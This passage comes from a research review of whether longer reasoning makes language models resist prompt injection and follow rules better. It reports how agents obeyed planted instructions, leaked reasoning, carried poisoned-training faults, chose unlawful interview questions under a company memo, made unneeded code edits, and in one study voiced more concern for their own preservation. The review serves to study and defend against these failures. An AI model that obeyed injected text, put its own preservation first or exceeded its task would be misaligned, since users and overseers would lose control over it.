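Wu and colleagues then looked at what happens when an attacker can read the reasoning. They counted a failure if unsafe material appeared anywhere in the reasoning, whatever the final answer was. By this measure, one model, R1-Qwen-14B, resisted about 90% of injections with 100 tokens of reasoning, but under 20% with 16,000.

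The chance of a leak grows with length, just as the chance of success grows with repeated attempts. If every token had a one in 10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, the chance of at least one leak would be 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The direction of the result is partly built into the measure, because a longer text is always at least as likely to contain something as its own opening is. Whether a leak matters depends on what the attacker wants. The attacker gains nothing if the model repeats a planted instruction in its reasoning and then rejects it, but an attacker who can read the reasoning does gain from a password written there.

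Hiding the reasoning reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In a public contest described by Wu and colleagues, participants extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini. Some models can also call tools while they reason, so a mistake can have effects before the final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models they could make such calls. The share of attacks that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The model had no real tools, so this evidence is preliminary, but it suggests that developers should require approval for consequential tool calls during the reasoning as well as after it.

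### Why some models gain more than others

The OpenAI experiments also included images altered to mislead a vision model. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that more reasoning reduced the success rate of these attacks only from 46% to 39%. To explain this, they propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble what the model saw in training. If a model badly misreads an image, further reasoning can't help it follow instructions about that image.

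McDonald and colleagues compared three related vision models that had received different amounts of adversarial training, or training on attacked examples. Each model classified 200 images, both before and after an attacker altered them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models answered directly and when they wrote out their reasoning first.

| Adversarial training | Original images: direct | Original images: with reasoning | Altered images: direct | Altered images: with reasoning |
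|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Heavy | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Reasoning helped all three models on the original images. On the altered images, the model without adversarial training gained 6.5 points and the one with the most adversarial training gained 11, a difference of nine images out of 200. McDonald and colleagues tested whether each gain differed from zero, but not whether the gains differed from one another, so this table is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

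Two further experiments support it better. In one, the attacker had full access to the model and adjusted an image step by step until the model gave the wrong answer. McDonald and colleagues added computation by repeating a protective instruction. With the most repetition, the average number of steps needed to fool the model with heavy adversarial training rose from 25 to 63, but only from 6 to 7 for the model without it. However, repeating an instruction is not the same as reasoning for longer.

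The other experiment tested one reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, before and after adversarial training of the part that processes images. Thousands of tokens of reasoning made the model significantly more robust only after this training. All these experiments involved images, so it is still a conjecture that the same holds for planted text. If it does, models with no training against attacks would gain least from long reasoning, so developers can't rely on it to protect such models.

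### When an agent decides to obey

More recent work on injections shows that thinking can also make an agent less safe. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, studied simulated agents that handled banking, workplace messages, office work and travel. They replayed each task up to the moment when the agent first read a planted instruction, then ran the rest of the task several times. If every run ended the same way, the outcome was already settled when the agent read the instruction; otherwise, something later decided it.

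They summarize this with a share V:

$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p(s)]}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}.$$

Here p(s) is the chance that the agent obeys the instruction after reading it in situation s, and ȳ is the average of p(s) over all situations. V is 1 if in each situation the agent either always or never obeys, and 0 if it is equally likely to obey in all of them. For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 without thinking and 0.62 with it. Thinking therefore shifted part of the decision from when the model read the instruction to when it reasoned afterward.

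To see when the decision formed, Jia and colleagues cut the agent's reasoning short at various points and had it continue from each point several times. In the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning resolved 36% of the uncertainty about the decision that remained when the agent read the instruction, and the first 70% resolved 62%. The agent's early reasoning affected what it did later, so the reasoning did more than justify a choice already made.

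More deliberation did not consistently lead to safer choices, as the attack success rates show:

| Model | Tasks | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All four groups | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | Banking | 94% | 69% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Banking and messages | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking and messages | 62% | 80% |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | Banking | 6% | 51% |

Jia and colleagues do not establish why the direction differs. Nemotron may have been too weak to carry out the planted task without thinking, like the o1 models at very low levels of reasoning. That can't easily explain the result for Gemini, which already obeyed most of the time. Every agent in the table also started from a history that Qwen3-8B had written, which weakens the comparison because the other models might have behaved differently in tasks they had handled from the start.

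The type of attack mattered as well. In banking, thinking cut Qwen3-8B's attack success rate from 60% to 38% when the planted text posed as a message from the user, but only from 36% to 29% when it openly told the agent to disregard its earlier instructions. The agent reasoned for about as long in both cases, so the number of tokens alone doesn't explain the difference.

Thinking also made results less repeatable. Two runs of the same task agreed 65 to 94% of the time with thinking, compared with 90 to 99% for most models without it. In the travel tasks, thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's attack success rate by 4.6 points overall, but a comparison using one run per task would have shown an increase 14% of the time, so small differences from single runs are weak evidence.

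### Results from newer models

Anthropic's system cards compare its models with thinking on and off, using many attempts per scenario. The figures below come from the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. They are the percentages of injection attempts that succeeded against models without additional safeguards. "Computer use" means operating a computer through its graphical interface.

| Model | Setting | Without thinking | With thinking |
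|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 17.44% | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 6.21% | 7.14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | 17.8% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Coding | 0.29% | 0.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Computer use | 6.04% | 2.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Browser | 1.01% | 0.93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding | 0.41% | 0.56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Computer use | 0.39% | 0.54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 4.30% | 3.70% |

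With Opus 4.8, thinking cut attackers' success by more than half in coding but nearly doubled it in the browser. The attacks in the two settings came from different sources, so the difference may be due to the attacks as much as the type of work. With Opus 5, thinking made little difference anywhere. Switching from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 reduced attackers' success much more than turning on thinking did in any row of the table.

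Persistence also helps attackers. In the coding test, they had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. At least one attempt succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 38 scenarios without thinking and in 23 with it, a smaller proportional drop than in the success rate per attempt. If one successful injection is enough to cause serious harm, the number of scenarios with a successful attack is the more relevant measure.

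On an outside benchmark, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 21.7% of cases with thinking and 14.8% without it. Anthropic's February 2026 card describes this unexpected result as a departure from earlier Claude models, in which thinking had increased resistance to injections. Anthropic couldn't find the cause because it had no access to the test scenarios. However, thinking hadn't always helped the older models. In the same card's computer-use test, single attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 41.8% of the time with thinking and 19.0% without it.

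A comparison of thinking on and off can't show whether each further increase in reasoning helps. Other companies' cards don't show this either. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 had a single score for prompt injection, and Google's card for its Gemini 3 models had none.

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested several effort levels. They trained a language model to attack GPT-5.6-Terra and gave the attacker ten attempts at each of 560 test cases.

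| Reasoning effort | Success per attempt | Cases with a success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

Each increase in effort helped slightly, but high effort prevented only about a tenth of the attacks that succeeded at low effort. If every attempt had the same independent 18.3% chance, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded in 87% of cases, instead of 45%. The attacker's successes were therefore concentrated in some cases, and raising the effort level protected few of those. The effect was much weaker than in OpenAI's arithmetic tests, where attack success fell towards zero, though the attacker here was trained specifically to defeat strong models.

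Safeguards outside the model protected Opus 4.8 from injection attacks in the browser far more effectively than changing how long it reasoned. Anthropic's "auto mode" flags suspicious content before the model acts on it and blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. With auto mode on, browser attacks succeeded 0.08% of the time, with or without thinking.

### Attacks that target the reasoning

Some attacks work by changing how a model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found that an attacker could induce o1-mini to reason less, which made other attacks more likely to succeed. The same attack worked less well on o1-preview. Developers can watch for unusually short reasoning, but unusually long reasoning is also a warning sign. At every effort setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of runs than in runs of median length. In some of these long runs, the model seemed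 stuck in an unproductive loop. Fortune (2025) reported on another study in which attackers used a model's long reasoning to get around its safeguards, with success rates above 80% in some tests.

More reasoning may also fail to remove a fault that an attacker planted during training. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), researchers corrupted training data so that a model would insert advertisements into its answers. The model did so about 80% of the time, regardless of its thinking budget. When the planted fault was a mistaken concept, a budget of 2,048 tokens reduced the attack's success by 12% compared with 512 tokens, but the flawed reasoning returned at 4,096 tokens and above.

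### What these experiments say about stakes

In most of these experiments, the researchers set the amount of reasoning. Comparing a model's long and short runs without doing so would be misleading, because a confusing attack can cause both a long run and a failure. At a given setting, the longest o1 runs failed more often, yet raising the setting made the models safer on average. Only comparing settings shows what a developer would gain by asking for more reasoning.

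None of the experiments, however, varied the stakes while keeping the attack the same. For example, none compared an injection that would move $10 with an otherwise identical one that would move $10,000. The arithmetic attacks could cause nothing worse than a wrong sum, and the bank transfers were simulated. The results therefore help estimate the marginal gain from thinking, Δ, but they don't show whether a model thinks longer when an attack could do more damage.

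Zaremba and colleagues suggest that developers could use more compute in high-stakes settings, since they can adjust the amount each time they run a model. Their results support this for the o1 models when the rules are clear. It would have been poor general advice for Opus 4.8, because turning on thinking made its coding agents harder to hijack but made its browser agents easier to hijack when they had no further safeguards.

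## Experiments on whether more reasoning improves rule-following

A model can break a rule without anyone tricking it. For example, a customer service agent may refund a non-refundable ticket because it overlooked a clause or misread an exception. Several research teams have measured policy adherence, which means keeping to the rules given for a task, with no attacker present. They tested the same model with reasoning on and off, or at different effort levels. The results depend heavily on the kind of rule.

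### Training models to reason about rules

The practice of training models to reason about written rules goes back to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024). Earlier methods used safety rules only to label good and bad answers, so the model had to infer the rules from the labels. OpenAI instead taught its o-series models the text of the rules.

It first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. Next it showed the model requests with the relevant rules, kept the model's best reasoning and answers, and deleted the rules from these records. Training on the records taught the model to reason about the rules from memory. Finally, a second model that could read the rules scored new answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

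In one published example, a user writes in a simple cipher to ask for an untraceable way to pay for a pornographic website. The o1 model decodes the message in its reasoning, recalls the rule against helping people evade the law, and refuses. On OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a given rate of refusing harmless requests. But these models differ in much more than whether they reason, so the comparison can't show how much of o1's advantage came from reasoning before it answered.

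*Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) tested a wide range of models on written behavioural and safety rules for five scenarios, and found that methods that make a model deliberate before answering helped models follow the rules. One of these methods, Align3, has the model reflect on its answer in stages, so the gain may come partly from telling the model what to think about, as well as from having it think more.

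### Rules that interact

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) separated simple rules from complicated ones. A model received a policy and a conversation between a user and a chatbot, and had to list every rule the chatbot had broken.

At the first level, each rule stands alone. The second level adds exceptions, which can excuse a breach, and conditions, which can make acceptable behaviour a breach. In a privacy example, advice that would normally comply with the policy violates it because the user mentions research and asks about location data, and a further rule then requires written consent. The third level keeps this structure but expresses the rules in invented concepts that the model has to learn from the policy.

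The table shows how often GPT-5.5 found exactly the right set of broken rules at its strongest effort setting. The last column compares that setting with low effort, using a score that gives partial credit for near misses.

| Level | Average number of rules | Exactly right | Gain from highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 16 | 54.0% | Small |
| Exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 5.5 points |
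| Invented concepts | 33 | 12.9% | 14.5 points |

To apply a rule with an exception, a model has to decide whether the basic rule applies, check whether the exception holds, and revise its first judgement if it does. It can work through these steps in written reasoning. A rule that stands alone takes fewer steps, so extra reasoning effort helps less.

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 judge one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered for it. This raised its score on exceptions and conditions from 56.8 to 69.9, a larger gain than raising effort produced, but lowered its score on separate rules from 70.7 to 64.5 and barely changed its score on invented concepts. A developer whose policy has many exceptions may therefore gain more from reorganizing it than from raising the model's reasoning effort.

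SafePyramid tests whether a model can recognize someone else's violations. This is easier to score than the model's own conduct but may not predict it. τ-bench is closer to real work. In its customer service tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company policy and changes records in a database.

In March 2025, Anthropic published results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a "think" tool, which lets the model write down its reasoning between actions. On airline tasks, the success rate rose from 0.370 to 0.570 with the tool and a prompt containing examples of how to reason about customer requests. On retail tasks, where the policy is easier to navigate, the tool alone raised the success rate from 0.783 to 0.812.

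The airline result overstates what thinking alone achieves. Without the tuned prompt, the tool helped less, about as much as Claude's ordinary extended thinking. The prompt's examples gave Claude guidance as well as a chance to think, and the test had no condition with the guidance but no thinking. An agent can also fail a τ-bench task for reasons other than breaking a rule.

Anthropic also measured consistency with a score called pass^k, the chance that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. This is stricter than requiring at least one success. An agent that handles a task correctly 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of doing so five times in a row. The improvement persisted up to k = 5, which matters for a company that must apply its policy to every customer.

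Anthropic found that the tool did not improve results when a task needed only one tool call or when the model had few constraints to follow. It later added a notice to the post recommending extended thinking instead of the tool in most cases, because extended thinking had improved and offered similar benefits.

### Rules about a changing situation

Some rules are simple to state but depend on facts that change during the task. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) studies this with a small, purpose-built file system. An agent had to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. After some of its commands, a background job switched one file's lock and reported which file, but not whether it was now locked. The agent could work this out from the history, which stayed in its prompt throughout.

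Mouseli and Moayedi found that reasoning reduced rule violations at every size of Qwen3 they tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. With reasoning, 1.4% to 2.3% did, depending on how much earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

They then replayed 400 saved situations, replacing Qwen3-8B's reasoning with different text. With no reasoning, 49% of its attempts broke the rule. With a string of dots as long as the reasoning, 47% did, so extra tokens alone made almost no difference. An accurate table of every file's lock reduced the figure to 32%, while the model's own reasoning reduced it to 6%.

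The result for the table suggests that tracking the locks was only part of the problem. In the original runs without reasoning, 106 of Qwen3-8B's 112 violations on log files involved a file that the history plainly described as locked and that no later event had changed. Reasoning seems to help the model apply the rule to information it already has.

When the reasoning is wrong, the same connection leads to violations. Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B reasoning written for a history that was identical except that the locked file was unlocked. The model then moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, although it never did so with its own reasoning.

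The timing of reasoning also matters, because notes from an earlier step go out of date when a lock changes. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B's notes correctly described a file as unlocked and a later event locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the model moved the file anyway in 31 of these cases, and with fresh reasoning it still did so in 21. All of these errors involved files whose locks had already changed before, and numbering the announcements roughly halved them. An agent that plans carefully at the start of a long task may therefore still need to reason again just before a consequential step.

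These are small models from one developer, tested on a deliberately simple task. The main comparison was between reasoning and no reasoning, not between long and short reasoning.

### Plain rules

Reasoning is less useful when a rule is easy to understand but must be followed exactly. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested five Qwen3 models on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas" or "write exactly 100 words". With thinking turned on, the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction fell by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points.

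That small average is the net result of larger changes in both directions. Between 10% and 20% of prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse. Thinking raised success by 5.3 points on instructions that require counting or coordinating parts of the answer, but lowered it by 8.5 points on instructions that require an exact form, where one stray word or punctuation mark counts as a failure.

Senthil Kumar sorted the instructions into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so some contrast between the groups was inevitable. But the contrast also appeared in four models from another family, Hunyuan, whose results were not used in the sorting. Thinking raised all four models' scores on counting and coordination by 10.6 to 20.1 points and lowered their scores on exact form by 5.3 to 9.6 points.

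Much of the harm from more reasoning comes from longer answers, which give the model more chances to break a rule. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers of similar length, the loss on rules about exact form shrank to about two points. For these rules, a program that checks the output and sends it back for correction would probably help more than further deliberation.

Results for tool use are similarly mixed. *CCTU* (2026) tested agents under limits on how they could use their tools. With thinking on, GPT-5.1 followed limits on particular tools better but exceeded the limit on total calls more often. This may be because thinking improved its planning but also led it to explore more.

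Older results were less favorable to reasoning. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) found that 13 of 14 models followed instructions less well on IFEval when prompted to reason first. Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. All 14 also did worse on ComplexBench, which combines several constraints in one request. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning always helps when there are many rules to coordinate. Some of the models, including Llama3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini, had no special training in reasoning, which may partly explain the declines.

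### When the task points the wrong way

A model may also reason well about the wrong question. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone, yet five recent models made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the effort level of GPT-5.4 mini. It correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high. More effort may help a little, but the rise is not statistically significant and each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so the test was too small to tell.

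Changing the instructions had a much clearer effect. Telling the agent to reproduce the bug first, then fix it or stop if there was nothing to fix, raised correct restraint from 60.5% to 88.5%. Telling it only to reproduce the bug and then address it lowered the figure to 47.5%. The agent apparently needed to know that doing nothing could count as success. Agents sometimes realized the bug was gone and edited the code anyway, so a better diagnosis would not have prevented those mistakes.

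The improved instructions also made the model miss more needed repairs. When Gloaguen and colleagues left the software only partly or wrongly repaired, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left it alone in 77.3% of cases with the ordinary prompt and 93.6% with the new one. A developer who uses such a prompt has to decide whether missed repairs are worse than unneeded changes, and adjusting the model's effort level doesn't remove the need for that decision.

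An instruction that conflicts with the law is a more serious case. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) asked models to prepare job interviews by choosing 25 questions from a bank of 200. Fifty of the questions were unlawful under US federal employment law, such as "Are you pregnant?" The Illegal Selection Rate (ISR) is the percentage of chosen questions that are unlawful. Choosing at random would give an ISR of 25%.

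When given only a description of the job, models rarely chose unlawful questions. Nghiem and colleagues then added workplace pressure, including a memo stating that company policy required interviewers to assess candidates in legally prohibited areas. The table gives the average ISR under that memo.

| Model | Thinking off or minimal | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.4% | 80.0% | 71.4% |
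| Qwen3 235B | 20.0% | 35.1% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.5% | 17.3% | 22.8% |

The increases from the first column to the second are statistically significant for Gemini and Qwen but not for Sonnet. Sonnet's runs with thinking also used a higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. But when the pressure came as a hiring manager's request, Gemini's average fell from 51% to 36% with low-effort thinking, although the change was not consistent across trials.

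Nghiem and colleagues conclude that, with more deliberation, Gemini and Qwen became more willing to do what the memo asked. By the memo's standard, they were following the rules better, but the memo conflicted with the law, and the prompt mentioned only the memo. Adding an instruction that named the relevant laws reduced Gemini's average ISR under the four kinds of pressure from 36.9% to 1.2%. That instruction was about 93 tokens long, while Gemini's thinking under the policy memo ran to about 2,000 tokens at low effort.

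A general principle can similarly mislead a model's reasoning. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models what a helper should do first in scenes such as a healthy girl playing in ankle-deep water next to a submerged camera. Many models chose to move the girl first, although she was in little danger and the camera was being ruined. In eight scenes selected because models often made this choice, Qwen3.5-27B with thinking correctly identified the greater risk every time but still put the person or animal first in 58% of conversations.

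Models chose people or animals over property 19 to 38 points more often when the principle that people or animals come first was inserted into their reasoning. Reminders of the physical facts moved choices the other way by at most 5.2 points. For these models, a familiar rule in the reasoning influenced the decision more than a correct estimate of the consequences did.

Models may also fail to think of a rule at the moment it applies. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested how reliably agents report their progress during a task. Adherence was 52 to 88 points lower partway through the task than at the end. In four models, turning thinking on changed mid-task adherence by −12.5 to +7.5 points, far too little to close the gap. But the models wrote only 114 to 218 characters of reasoning on average, so longer thinking might have had a larger effect.

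### Reasoning for too long

Past some point, more reasoning can make a model worse at a task it handles well with little thought. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to find such cases. In the simplest, the model reads that you have, for example, an apple and an orange, followed by some irrelevant mathematics, and must answer how many fruits you have, which is always two.

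Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer, and to about 80% when the distraction was computer code. In their written reasoning, the models considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details, apparently because they were trying to use everything in the prompt. OpenAI's o3 was much less affected by the distractions, and its accuracy rose with more reasoning when the distraction was code.

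In another task, models predicting grades started with sensible assumptions about which factors mattered, but with longer reasoning some shifted to plausible factors that predicted grades poorly. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely corrected this. In tests of attitudes towards safety, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own preservation as it reasoned for longer.

Gema and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length by asking for different amounts of reasoning. They also let a model answer each question five times without a set budget and compared its shorter attempts with its longer ones. Accuracy often fell more steeply in this second comparison. With five mathematical distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest attempts to 30% in its longest, a pattern that did not appear when the researchers set the budget.

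The two methods gave conflicting results on logic puzzles. Several models did better when asked to reason more, but when no budget was set, longer attempts tended to be less accurate. As in the attack experiments, a long attempt may be a symptom of confusion, so asking models to reason more is the better test. It still made Claude Opus 4 do worse on the counting tasks.

The team designed the tasks to produce these failures. On standard arithmetic benchmarks in the same research, accuracy stayed high with extended reasoning. The failures are still a reason to test a particular task at several effort levels before assuming that the highest is the safest, especially when the prompt contains a lot of irrelevant material, as an agent's often does.

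### Why a clean record may not be enough

Low reasoning effort may be enough for routine work. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) had two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol, carry out 14 office tasks, such as coding invoices and processing refunds. Each task had a target of 100% completion, but it included one item that the rules did not allow the agent to complete and a forbidden tool that would complete it anyway. In one task, the agent had to suspend an invoice because it had no contract, but the agent also had a tool that only a manager was supposed to use.

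In 840 runs, divided equally between low and maximum effort, the agents followed the rules every time. Low-effort runs used about 43% fewer output tokens and 20% less time. Even at maximum effort, the typical run contained fewer than 500 reasoning tokens, which suggests that the tasks gave the models little to reason about.

Some runs also included a message that using the forbidden tool would count towards the target, which was meant to make the tool more tempting. In most of these runs, the message arrived after the agent had set the item aside. Only 30 runs received it in time, and 28 of those were at maximum effort, so the evidence that a low-effort agent resists this extra temptation comes from only two runs.

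The broader result is based on 420 low-effort runs with no violations. If the runs were independent, the true violation rate would be below about 0.7% with 95% confidence. That assumption is optimistic because the runs repeat the same 14 tasks, and running an invoice task for the thirtieth time reveals little about tasks outside the set.

A rate well below 0.7% can still matter. An agent that broke a rule once in 1,000 runs would have a 66% chance of completing 420 runs without a violation. A company that used it for 100,000 jobs would expect about 100 violations. Researchers would need about 3,000 independent runs with no violations to establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. By the usual statistical standards, they would need about 47,000 runs at each effort level to find out whether maximum effort halves a rate of one in 1,000.

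The cost of a violation determines whether such a small difference is worth paying for. Maximum effort added about 400 output tokens to a typical run, which comes to 0.4 cents at the earlier price of one cent per thousand tokens, excluding the extra input and time. If a violation costs $5, the higher setting pays for itself by preventing one violation in every 1,250 runs. If a violation costs $10,000, it only has to prevent one in every 2.5 million runs.

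No experiment of this size could detect either effect. Low effort is a reasonable choice for these tasks when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. For a $10,000 payment, a developer could reasonably choose more effort without proof that it helps, after checking that it does no harm on that kind of task. Removing the agent's forbidden tool would prevent this violation at any effort level.

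## Whether models think longer when more is at stake

Reasoning models think more about tasks that look complicated. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether these models also think more, without being directed to, about tasks where an error would do more harm. If a model already thought longer about a $10,000 payment than about a $5 one, a developer would not need to raise the effort setting for the larger payment.

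### Thinking length on software issues

He and colleagues recorded how long five reasoning models thought about issues from SWE-bench Lite. A separate language model had sorted the issues into three classes by how serious a failure would be. A failure in the lowest class would affect only things like formatting or documentation. One in the middle class would be a contained fault, such as a crash in a rare case. One in the highest class would silently corrupt data, bypass permissions or permanently delete something.

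| Model | Issues | Token limit | Rank correlation of thinking with seriousness | Extra thinking, highest class against lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 300 | 4,096 | +0.002 | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 | 16,000 | +0.203 | 20.5% |
| o4-mini | 171 | 12,000 | +0.239 | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 300 | 8,192 | hit the limit on 99% of issues | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 171 | 24,000 | hit the limit on 54% of issues | – |

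The length of Qwen3-8B's thinking varied from issue to issue but was unrelated to how serious the issue was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini thought somewhat longer about more serious issues, and neither correlation is likely to be due to chance.

The results for the last two models are largely inconclusive. A limit that cuts off nearly every task hides any difference in how long a model would have thought. DeepSeek-R1 did finish on 46% of the issues, and the relation there was weak and not statistically significant. But these were the issues on which it thought least, so they are a poor sample.

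### How much more thinking would be enough

He and his colleagues call the increases for Claude and o4-mini inadequate. That isn't obviously right, because the best amount of thinking may grow only with the logarithm of the stakes. The table below applies the earlier formulas with the same starting error rate and token price, using λ = 0.5 for the exponential curve.

| Curve and cost of a minor failure | Extra thinking if a serious failure costs 10 times as much | Extra thinking if it costs 100 times as much |
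|---|---|---|
| Exponential, $1 | 77% | 154% |
| Exponential, $100 | 30% | 61% |
| Power curve with α = 1, any cost | 216% | 900% |

By this standard, o4-mini's 31% would be about right if a minor failure cost $100 and a serious one $1,000, but far too little if a minor failure were a typo and a serious one meant weeks of repairing records. Claude's 20.5% is below every figure in the table. The three classes have no dollar values, so we can't tell from the audit which row applies.

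Logarithmic growth could justify a small increase in thinking, but it doesn't explain a low rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the tasks. If the issues differed only in their stakes, even a tiny increase in thinking with each step in seriousness would put them in the right order. The correlation would be about 0.84 on the full set of 300 issues (it can't reach 1 because many issues share a class). Real issues also differ in how much thinking helps, and a good policy would respond to that too, which would lower the correlation. For the Claude agent, a larger thinking budget did not reliably improve results, so it may have lost little by not thinking much longer about serious issues.

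A better test would change only the stakes of a task, for instance by placing the same bug in a hobby project and in a hospital's records system. Otherwise, something else about serious issues, such as longer descriptions, could account for the extra thinking.

### Exams with a shared budget

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test, using exam points in place of harm. They gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, showed the points for each question, and set one budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. They told the models to maximize the total score. A model could take the questions in any order, skip some and come back to others. Once the budget ran out, it gave its final answers in a separate step that didn't count toward the budget.

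Fan and colleagues varied the points and order of the same set of questions. In one version, they randomly assigned each question between 1 and 15 points, so that points were not systematically related to difficulty or position. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

Each model wrote one continuous stretch of reasoning, so the researchers used the labels Q1, Q2 and so on to estimate how much of it belonged to each question. They counted the text from one label to the next as work on the first label's question. This is approximate, because a model can mention one question while working on another. To exclude passing mentions, they counted a question as attempted only if it had at least 200 tokens or two separate stretches of text.

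The table shows the average correlation, across the seven models, between the number of tokens a model used on a question and the question's points, position in the exam and difficulty.

| Questions in the exam | Points | Position | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.17 | +0.33 |
| 10 | +0.04 | −0.38 | +0.26 |
| 20 | +0.11 | −0.48 | +0.11 |

Points had almost no effect. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and thought less and less about the later ones, especially in long exams. The slight response to points in the longest exams came from the open models, which averaged +0.16, while the two DeepSeek-V4 models averaged about zero. DeepSeek-V4 Flash made real attempts at an average of 4.5 questions in exams of 10 and 4.7 in exams of 20, so doubling the exam's length hardly changed how many it tried.

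A model can have a low correlation with points and still judge well, since a sensible student might answer an easy 15-point question in a few lines and spend much longer on a harder one worth 10. Fan and colleagues therefore also estimated how many points each question offered per token. They had every model attempt each question separately with up to 40,960 tokens, recorded how many it used, and gave a value of zero to questions it still got wrong. Ranking questions by this estimate is close to ranking tasks by stakes times gain per unit of compute.

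The models did no better by this measure. When points were assigned at random and the easiest questions came first, the questions they attempted overlapped with the best-value ones by 59%, the same as picking at random would give. The overlap with the earliest questions was 76%. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model couldn't solve even with the large budget.

How much this habit lowers scores depends on the order of the questions. Working straight through was nearly the best strategy when easy questions carried the most points and came first. Fan and colleagues also tested the same questions, with the same points and budget, but put the hard, low-value ones first. The two DeepSeek-V4 models still tended to start at the top, and their scores fell by 16 to 19 percentage points on average.

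Asking the five open models to plan how they would divide the budget raised the share of questions they attempted in 20-question exams from 40% to 54%. But it did not make them favor questions worth more points. The average correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08, and for Qwen3-32B it fell from 0.20 to 0.03. The models spread their tokens more evenly across questions, whatever their point value.

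In long exams, splitting the budget equally among the questions can work better than letting the model divide it. When Fan and colleagues sent each question separately with an equal share of the budget, all seven models scored higher on the 20-question exams, by 5 points on average. On five-question exams, the shared budget worked slightly better. Separate prompts also prevent the questions from interfering with one another, so the equal split may not explain the whole gain. Still, it makes sense for a developer with a batch of tasks for a model like these to send them separately, or at least to put the ones with the most at stake first.

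The pattern also appeared when four of the models had to predict the output of short computer programs. The correlation between effort and points was about 0.02, and the models worked in almost exactly the order on the page.

Exam points are a weak substitute for harm, though. A wrong answer scored the same as a blank, whereas a faulty database migration is much worse than no migration. Models may also have learned to treat an exam as a list to work through, and might react differently to a warning that a mistake would erase a customer's records. Neither the exam study nor the audit of software issues included any of the newest systems, such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.

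### Planning ahead and learning to skip

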